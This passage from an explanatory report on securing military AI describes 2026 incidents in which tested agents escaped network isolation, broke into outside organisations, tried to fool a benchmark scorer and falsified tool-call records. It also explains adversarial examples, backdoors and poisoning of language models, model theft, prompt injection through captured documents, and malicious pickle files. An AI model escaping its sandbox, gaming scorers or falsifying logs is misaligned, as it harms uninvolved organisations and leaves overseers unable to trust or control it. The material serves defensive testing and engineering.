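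A model's stated belief is therefore weak evidence of how it will act. Anthropic tested this by restarting the original Mythos 5 run at chosen points with altered evidence about whether the target was real. Clearer signs of a real target made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the preceding run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Any tester who can rerun an agent can use this method by keeping the task constant, varying the signs that it is a test and comparing the agent's actions.

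The safeguards around a model also affect its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during one cybersecurity test by a factor of more than 100. Tests with and without safeguards are therefore not interchangeable, because testing without them shows what the model is capable of, while testing with them is closer to what users will encounter.

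Experience with a model in use can provide some of the evidence that tests miss. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage and agreed with the conclusion, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An army that waits for this kind of evidence has to let others take the early risk, and the evidence comes from civilian users, whose work differs from that of soldiers.

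### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, agents being tested broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. The largest case began in July with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do, and meant to keep them isolated from the Internet and from one another. The agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

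Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

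Impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read about the benchmark online and expected the scorer to check how they had found the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

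The agents also made some of the evidence unreliable by falsifying tool calls, which Wijk and colleagues estimate appeared in about 7 percent of the transcripts they analysed. The cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about events up to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The investigators could not run the main model involved and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They warn that it made mistakes and might have misled them. METR has called for broader inquiries that would also trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which, according to The Decoder, could take weeks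 or months.

The explanation of why the safeguards failed therefore comes from OpenAI, although its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and forbidden Internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. The monitors that check models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the incident.

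OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six harmful runs among 141,006, all in tests built by the contractor Irregular. The instructions said that the models had no Internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

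Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had said, and attributed the models' actions to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

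Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, though The Record notes that the company gave no total. At Anthropic's initial rate of six in 141,006, a tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such case. A trial of a few thousand runs would probably show none, so testers have to build the environment assuming that an agent will try to leave it.

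### Engineering a safer test environment

Testers should check every network path from inside the test machine before each series of runs and block everything the test doesn't need, because telling an agent that it has no Internet access does not cut the connection. OpenAI now aims to prevent any single compromised program or service from opening a route, on its own, to the Internet or another internal network. Irregular wants to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching web address since the last one. The instructions should also list the systems that the agent may touch; Anthropic's prompts had set no such limits.

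Testers should confirm that each task has a solution and give the agent credit for reporting that it cannot finish. Some tests of the most capable models need unsolved problems. A firm limit on time and computation is especially important for these tests because agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the Hugging Face incident.

Somebody with the authority to stop the runs also has to watch them. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Cybersecurity tests are difficult to monitor because, as Irregular observes, the permitted actions also look like attacks. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the model's target as simulated. Monitors should therefore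 check actions and network traffic as well. The falsified transcripts are a reason to keep independent logs on a machine the agent can't reach, because otherwise the record can't be relied on for scoring or a later investigation.

Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that attackers use the Internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with a model. Testers can supply copies of selected websites or a monitored connection to a short list of addresses, but they will still miss some of what an agent could do with full access. They must accept this limitation unless they can show that full access is safe. The agent at headquarters is an easier case because testers can connect its flight-request tool to a dummy scheduling system that looks the same as the real one, and leave the real one off the test network.

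## Attacks on machine-learning systems and the limits of defences

A dummy scheduling system protects outsiders from the headquarters agent, but outsiders can still attack the agent. An attacker chooses the cases a system has to handle, so a detector that misses one truck in a hundred by chance could miss every truck in a convoy if the enemy finds the right pattern to paint on the roofs.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

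Before choosing defences, a team needs a threat model of the kind Mohaisen and Chen insisted on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

An attacker may want to cause wrong answers, make the system too slow or unreliable to use, or learn secrets such as the training data. With a general-purpose model, he may also want help that the developer has tried to block. In a white-box attack he knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack he can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Testers use white-box attacks to find the worst case, but such attacks are also possible in the field, because an enemy who recovers a crashed drone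 may recover the weights stored on it.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker must reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data collection and training | Some training images or labels | Tanks labelled as tractors in a public collection |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Some training data, and later the scene | A painted mark that makes the detector ignore a tank |
| Adversarial example | Use | The scene or the image | A pattern on a truck's roof |
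| Model extraction | Use | The model's inputs and outputs | A copy of a detector that a supplier offers online |
| Training-data leakage | Use | The model's inputs and outputs | An estimate of how many training pictures show snow |
| Prompt injection | Use | Any document that the agent reads | An instruction hidden in an old report |

An intruder can also tamper with the model file itself, which is a question of provenance.

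A threat model for the detector might be that the enemy wants to hide tanks, has the weights from a crashed drone, can paint his own vehicles and cannot tamper with the training data. Testers should then use white-box attacks, because the enemy has the weights, and try painted patterns, because he can paint vehicles. The assumption about the training data needs checking, because the builders may have used public image collections that anyone could have contributed to.

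MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks that includes real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. In one incident, somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. A team can use the NIST classification to check that it has considered every type of attack, and ATLAS to see how particular attacks unfolded. The team still has to judge which attacks its enemy is likely to try, a question Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside in the NIST classification.

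### How small changes fool a model

Take a very simple model that looks at a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. It multiplies the brightness xᵢ of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight wᵢ and adds the results:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

If s is above zero, the model reports a truck. An attacker who wants to hide the truck darkens each pixel slightly where its weight is positive and brightens it slightly where the weight is negative. Every change then lowers the score. With 10,000 pixels, weights of average size 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each pixel, the score falls by

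10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The score for a truck falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the model fails to detect it. A brightness change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual 0–255 scale, too little for most people to see.

Random noise has far less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, random changes of 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less than the attack. A detector can therefore do well on noisy test images and still be easy to fool.

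A deep network is not linear, but small changes affect it in roughly the same way. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how the error ℓ responds to each pixel, then move every pixel in the direction that increases it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; w), y))

Here ε is the size of the change, and ∇ₓ ℓ lists how much the error grows as each pixel gets brighter. Training uses almost the same calculation, but changes the weights to reduce the error. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and keep the total change within a limit.

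Keeping the weights secret makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them. An attacker who can query the model can alter an image repeatedly and observe how the output changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a separate detector, find images that fool it and try them on the target, since models trained for the same task often share weaknesses.

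A pattern on a real truck has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through an unknown camera. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated views. Researchers have misled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face-recognition systems with printed spectacle frames. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, because the pattern has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes.

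### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who can change enough training labels can make a detector perform badly on everything. The team will usually notice, because precision and recall fall in ordinary tests. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

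An attacker could do the same to the vehicle detector by contributing training pictures of tanks that have a white triangle on the turret and no bounding box. The detector would learn to miss tanks with the triangle but would find ordinary tanks as well as before, so a test set without white triangles would not reveal the attack. Reproducing the training bit for bit would not reveal it either if the bad pictures were in the declared collection.

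Defenders can search the training data for unusual examples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or examine the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most of these methods were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and cleaning the data works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each were enough to poison a language model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of that length. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

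The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated each combination with three seeds. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

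Souly and colleagues gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the normal training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the effect was similar, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

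In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

These results undermine the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the poison, but they do not show that 250 web pages could plant a backdoor in a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the extensive training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour,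 and a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action might need more poisoned examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and many current models are far larger.

The study covers only language models, so its figure of 250 cannot be applied to a vehicle detector. But a detector's training set may be so small that it hardly matters whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the images or a fixed number. In a set of 5,000 images, 1 percent is only 50.

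### Stealing the model or its training data

Some attackers want to copy the model instead of fooling it. If the simple linear model above returns its exact score, an attacker can send it 10,000 black images, each with a different pixel turned white. Each score equals one weight, so he recovers the entire model. He usually can't recover a deep network this exactly, but he can send it many images and train his own model on the answers. The copy is often a step towards another attack, because he can use white-box methods on it and try the results on the original. The supplier can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get round these measures.

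Models can also leak information about their training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular example. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so a simple method is to guess that an example was in the training set if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. Property inference estimates what share of the training data has some feature. An enemy who learned that a third of a detector's training images showed snow might guess where the army expected to fight.

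Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, especially when an attacker supplies the words that came before it. The hidden instructions and documents in a model's current input are easier to extract. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60 percent of the hidden instructions for some models. If the headquarters agent has secret reports in its input, anyone who can question it might obtain parts of them.

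Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one training example. The training program adds random noise so that, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

In this formula ε measures the permitted leakage. At ε = 0.1, including an example can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely. But a small ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose much larger values. The 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, for which the factor is about 330 million. The formal guarantee is then almost meaningless, although the real leakage may be far smaller than the guarantee allows. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the model, and several studies found that it failed to stop property inference.

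### Instructions hidden in documents

Ordinary programs keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this. An enemy who expects the headquarters agent to search captured messages could write in one of them that any automated reader should omit vehicles near a certain bridge, or request the next flight over an empty valley. The officer who asked for the summary would not see that line.

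Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations in which hidden instructions made models give false summaries, stop using a search tool or send private data to an attacker's web address. An infected email could also make an email assistant send copies of the email to the user's contacts. Developers can mark untrusted text, use a second model to look for attacks, or train models to give less weight to instructions in documents. None of these measures provides full protection, and the second model may fail on the same inputs as the first.

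### Training on attacks, and proving resistance

Adversarial training is a direct response to adversarial examples. During training, the program attacks each image, then uses the altered image with its correct label. In place of the ordinary average error, it tries to minimise

(1/n) Σ max ℓ( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where the maximum is over all changes δᵢ no larger than a chosen limit. In practice the program can only search for a bad change, so a stronger search generally produces a more resistant model. If the search takes ten steps, each training step costs roughly eleven times as much. The model also usually becomes less accurate on ordinary images, and it has practised only against the kind of change used in training. A detector trained against faint noise may still miss a truck with a bold pattern on its roof.

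Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each and reports the most common answer. An attacker's small change hardly matters because the noise swamps it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

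can alter the reported answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The attack on the linear model changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, which gives a size of 1 and puts this practically invisible change outside the guaranteed radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white is also a change of size 1, so the guarantee does not cover even a tiny sticker.

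The guarantee also doesn't cover rotation, poisoned training data or an answer that was wrong to begin with. The system has to estimate pA and pB from a limited number of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the stated radius is too large. Hundreds of copies per frame may be too many for a drone's computer. More noise increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they rarely do, because noise also makes trucks harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range from black to white.

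Formal verification avoids sampling error by using mathematical proof to check every permitted change, but it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks.

Researchers usually report a defence's robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still gets right after an attacker has altered each one within a stated limit. This figure is too high if a better attack exists. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers that come with a guarantee, so it may be too low. If a model has 60 percent robust accuracy and 45 percent certified accuracy, its true accuracy under attack lies between the two. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare because the assumptions and methods differ. A buyer should ask for accuracy on ordinary images and robust accuracy on the same images, along with the limit and the attack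 used.

Attackers who know how a defence works and adapt to it have defeated many defences that looked strong when they were first published.

### Defences that interfere with one another

A team that fears several attacks will want several defences, but one defence can weaken another. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests combinations automatically. The researchers began with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, and six had code with bugs that the researchers could not fix. They could use 11 of the 35, which they tested in more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier.

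The researchers compared 15 pairs of defences with the results of earlier work and found that eight pairs conflicted. For example, adversarial training conflicted with watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that an owner plants in a model to prove ownership later. This makes sense because a watermark resembles a backdoor, and adversarial training tends to suppress it.

The timing of a defence also mattered. Adversarial training conflicted with a method that removes backdoors after training, but it worked well with one that removes unusual examples before training. The order of two steps within the same stage also changed the result for some combinations of defences. Removing unusual examples before adding a watermark generally worked better than removing them afterwards, perhaps because the removal step can mistake watermark examples for poison.

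Sharma and colleagues also report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95 percent of combinations. This figure overstates the harm because it includes improvements. They also count any change above 2 percent as interference, although they accept differences of up to 3 percent as normal variation when reproducing a published result. Some of the smaller effects may therefore be chance. All the tests used one model design and one collection of small images, so the same conflicts may not occur in a vehicle detector. The full set of defences should be tested together, since separate tests can miss conflicts.

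### Do such attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Sceptics point out that a real enemy can't adjust 10,000 pixels inside a drone's camera. He may not know which detector the drone uses, and mud, shadow or a change of angle could spoil a pattern printed to fool it. He could also hide the target under a tarpaulin, which is cheaper.

Experience with criminals partly supports this view. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 pages designed to deceive the system among 4,600 that it had marked as uncertain. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks in the second half of 2020. These involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.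 One man allegedly used wigs to get past the company's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Attackers who use only simple tricks are still a serious threat, because models fail on many inputs that nobody optimised. Testers of the vehicle detector should start with nets, mud, paint and dummy tanks, which any army can obtain, and then try optimised patterns. An army also has more reason than a fraudster to invest in better methods, since a pattern that works on one truck can be used on a thousand. The lack of public reports from battlefields is weak evidence of safety, because a commander whose drones missed a convoy may never find out, and one who does has good reason to keep quiet.

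Poisoning is harder to carry out because the attacker has to reach the training data. Most known cases involve systems that kept learning from data supplied by the public. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day, and spammers have sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. A detector that retrains automatically on images from the field has the same weakness, because the enemy decides what those images show.

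### Limiting what a model may do

No known defence makes a model fully reliable under attack, so it is safer to limit the harm a model can cause when an attack succeeds. Security engineers do this by giving each part of a system only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. Even a low success rate is dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works 1 percent of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 300 of them has a 95 percent chance that at least one will work. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour.

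They suggest that designers assume prompt injection can succeed wherever a model reads untrusted text. One option is to use several models with different permissions. At headquarters, one model could read captured messages but have no tools. It would pass on only a vehicle type from a fixed list, a number and a map square, and ordinary code would reject anything else. A second model could request flights but would never see the messages. The scheduling system could allow at most two requests a day, each within a set area and already approved by an officer.

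These limits don't depend on what the model has learned, so engineers can check them with ordinary software tests. A successful attack might waste two flights, but the enemy couldn't use the agent to read the personnel files or redirect the whole fleet.

This protection has drawbacks. An agent that can't pass on free text will omit details an officer might need. A permitted field can still contain a lie, such as a report of twelve tanks where there are none. An officer who approves fifty sensible requests in a row may stop reading them. The limits are also software that agents can sometimes get round, as OpenAI's agents did with the restrictions on their test network in July 2026. Even so, finding and repairing a faulty permission is easier than finding every sentence that could mislead a language model.

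Least privilege helps less with the vehicle detector, which has few permissions to remove. The team can prevent a single detection from changing the drone's route or triggering any other action without a human decision. But that does not help if a painted pattern hides a tank, because the harm comes from the missed detection. The remedy is another source of information, though adding a thermal camera to the same model may not be enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that models trained on several kinds of input can still fail when an attacker alters only one. Running a separate thermal detector and flagging every disagreement for the operator would force the enemy to fool both detectors, but would also give the operator more false alarms to check.

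## Proving where a model came from and that it is unaltered

A second detector gives no protection if somebody replaced the weights of both before they reached the drone. Tests might reveal a crude swap, but a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include its trigger. The buyer therefore needs to know each detector's provenance, which is a checkable record of its data, code, training and later changes.

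### The detector's supply chain

Suppose a contractor downloads a base model from a public website and buys labels for its drone images from another firm. It fine-tunes the model on the labelled images using open-source libraries, then converts the result for the drone's chip, usually by storing each weight with fewer digits. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps.

| Step | What an attacker could change | What the buyer can ask for |
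|---|---|---|
| Public base model | The weights, or code hidden in the file | The publisher's signature and the exact version |
| Purchased labels | The boxes around chosen vehicles | Hashes of the files, and a sample to check by hand |
| Software libraries | A release, by adding malicious code | A list of every library, with version and hash |
| Fine-tuning | The images, the settings or the finished weights | A signed record of the training run |
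| Conversion | The converted weights | A signed record linking them to the originals |
| Delivery | Any of the files | The contractor's signature, checked before each use |

### From a hash to a signature

The hashes that engineers use to compare training runs can also reveal tampering. SHA-256, a common hashing method, gives each file a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If the contractor reads out the detector's hash over the telephone, the buyer can check that it matches the hash of the delivered file. A hash posted beside the file offers much less protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

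A digital signature ties the hash to somebody who holds a secret. In RSA, a long-established method, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, private. The signature on a hash h is

s = hᵈ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The buyer checks that

sᵉ mod n = h

With the toy values n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The buyer computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If an intruder alters the weights and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To sign the altered file, the intruder needs d and could calculate it by splitting n into its prime factors. This is easy for 33, but a real n has more than 600 digits.

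A model usually consists of several files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing them together, which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed. It works as follows:

1. The contractor's program hashes every file, including the weights and settings.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
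3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature separately, leaving the model files unchanged.
4. The buyer's program checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to a signer the buyer trusts.
5. It hashes the files on the buyer's disk and compares each result with the manifest.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that buyers repeat the check just before loading the model, since somebody could alter a file after the download. On a drone, that means checking at every start.

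A thief who steals a private key can sign anything in its owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates that tie each signature to an identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a log records signing events, so a company can look for signatures it didn't make. A military supplier may not want its models in a public log, but the OpenSSF format also works with private keys and private Sigstore servers.

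### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who controlled the signer's key or account signed these exact files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the training data were clean or that the model is good. If the labelling firm left the boxes off tanks with a white triangle, the contractor could sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and the buyer's check would succeed. The check would also succeed if a thief signed the files with the contractor's key, or if somebody delivered last year's detector with its genuine signature. The buyer also has to check the version.

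A signer can include other claims, such as the name of a training set or a test score. Nobody can alter these claims without invalidating the signature, but the signature on a claim of 90 percent recall proves only who made the claim. CoSAI expects buyers to stop trusting signers who make false claims. This should deter a company with a reputation to lose, but hardly a hostile intelligence service using a front company.

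Publishers have begun to sign models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the format. These are the participants' own accounts, and they don't measure how many users check the signatures.

NVIDIA's signature on a base model no longer matches once the contractor fine-tunes or converts the weights. The contractor has to sign the new files, and the buyer needs evidence that the new files came from the originals.

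### Build records and bills of materials

A signed build record lists the inputs and outputs of one step by their hashes. For the detector, two records might read:

base weights (a) + labelled images (b) + training code (c) → detector weights (d)

detector weights (d) + conversion program (e) → drone file (f)

The buyer hashes the file on the drone, gets f and finds the record that lists f as its output. That record lists d as its input, and the first record traces d to the base weights, whose hash, a, should appear in the publisher's signed manifest. If an insider had replaced the weights between training and conversion, the second record would show a different hash in place of d.

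The training machine should produce the record automatically, since a person filling in a form may leave something out. An attacker who controls that machine can still make it sign a false record. CoSAI recommends signing the model when training ends and again when it is published, because an insider could tamper with it in between.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. It has less detail than a build record on how the parts were combined, but it is easier to search. When somebody finds malicious code in one version of a library, an army with SBOMs can look up which systems contain that version instead of asking every contractor. The detector's SBOM should also list its base model and data sets.

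Many public models lack the information for such a list. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6 percent named a base model in their metadata and 7.1 percent named their training data. Some models have no base model to name, so the first figure exaggerates the gap, but almost every model has training data. The missing information matters when a base model turns out to be unsafe. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 flagged models and found that 136 of them, less than 1 percent, had served as the base for 419 others. Anyone using one of those 419 would need to know its ancestry to discover the problem.

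### Model files that run code

Loading some model files can run an attacker's code before the model processes any images. Python's pickle format stores a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file carries them out. One instruction can import almost any Python function and another can call it, so an attacker can use them to run system commands of his choice. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows a model file that would delete everything on the user's machine. An attacker who wants to steal passwords would let the rest of the file load normally, so that the detector still works and nobody suspects the file.

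Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the weights and a description of their layout, but no executable code. This prevents the attack described above, but it doesn't make the weights trustworthy, because a backdoored detector works just as well in this format. The program that runs the model can also contain malicious code.

Pickle files remain common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in about 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of any age and the second only new ones, so the difference doesn't measure a decline. A contractor who picks an older base model may well encounter the format.

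Since November 2024, PyTorch's default loader has allowed only a short list of functions in pickle files. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent had at least one model this loader would reject. They built a loader that works out a suitable list for each software library. It blocked every malicious model in their test but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models. Builders of a vehicle detector are therefore especially likely to have this problem and may be tempted to turn the protection off.

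Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, according to Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner follows the file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses automated analysis to judge what the file would do. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of 959 harmless ones. Even if the 92 were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.2 percent, and attackers can study a published scanner. A safer policy is to refuse pickle files. If the only available base model is a pickle file, the contractor can load it once on an isolated computer with nothing worth stealing, save the weights as safetensors and record the hashes of both files.

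### A compromised library in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use language models from many suppliers, so the headquarters agent might well depend on it. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner used in building LiteLLM. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index where developers get Python libraries, the compromise exposed a token, and malicious releases of LiteLLM then appeared on the index. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the two releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to 24 March. Two malicious releases of another library, telnyx, followed three days later.

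The LiteLLM releases collected passwords, cloud credentials and database keys and sent them to the attackers' server. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts the library's normal downloads at more than 95 million a month. The security company SOCRadar estimates that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations, but the attackers did not necessarily steal data from all of them. Removing the releases did not end the danger, because stolen credentials work until their owners replace them.

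A similar attack came closer to the tools used to build a vehicle detector. On 30 April, the developer of PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, announced that attackers had compromised some of its releases. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hidden code ran as soon as a developer imported the library. These accounts describe stolen credentials, not altered models, but a training machine may hold the password to the store of finished weights, or even the key that signs them.

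Contractors can reduce this risk by installing only library versions whose hashes they have already approved, so a new release can't enter a training machine automatically. An SBOM helps them find any machine that installed a bad version. Checking that a package came from the project's own account would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers had the project's credentials.

### Rebuilding as a check

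The LiteLLM packages differed from the project's public source code, and SOCRadar reports that users who installed the library directly from that source were unaffected. A second party can expose such a difference by building the package from the published source on its own machine and comparing the hashes. To escape notice, an attacker would have to alter both builds in the same way. The comparison cannot detect a change to the source code itself, because both builds will contain it.

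Rebuilding from source and comparing hashes is practical for much ordinary software because a build often takes minutes, and developers can remove harmless differences such as timestamps. Rebuilding a large trained model requires a great deal of computing and the training data, which may be secret. Unless the builders made the arithmetic repeatable, as they did for the language model OPEN-1B, even a rerun without tampering will produce a different hash, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

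An army could still rebuild most of its detector. Fine-tuning a small model takes little enough compute to repeat on the same type of hardware, starting from the signed base weights. Conversion takes even less, though some conversion programs choose between equivalent calculations by timing them and may produce different files on each run. In that case, the buyer can run the original and converted detectors on the same images and investigate any large differences in their bounding boxes. This comparison would catch a careless substitution but could miss a backdoor.

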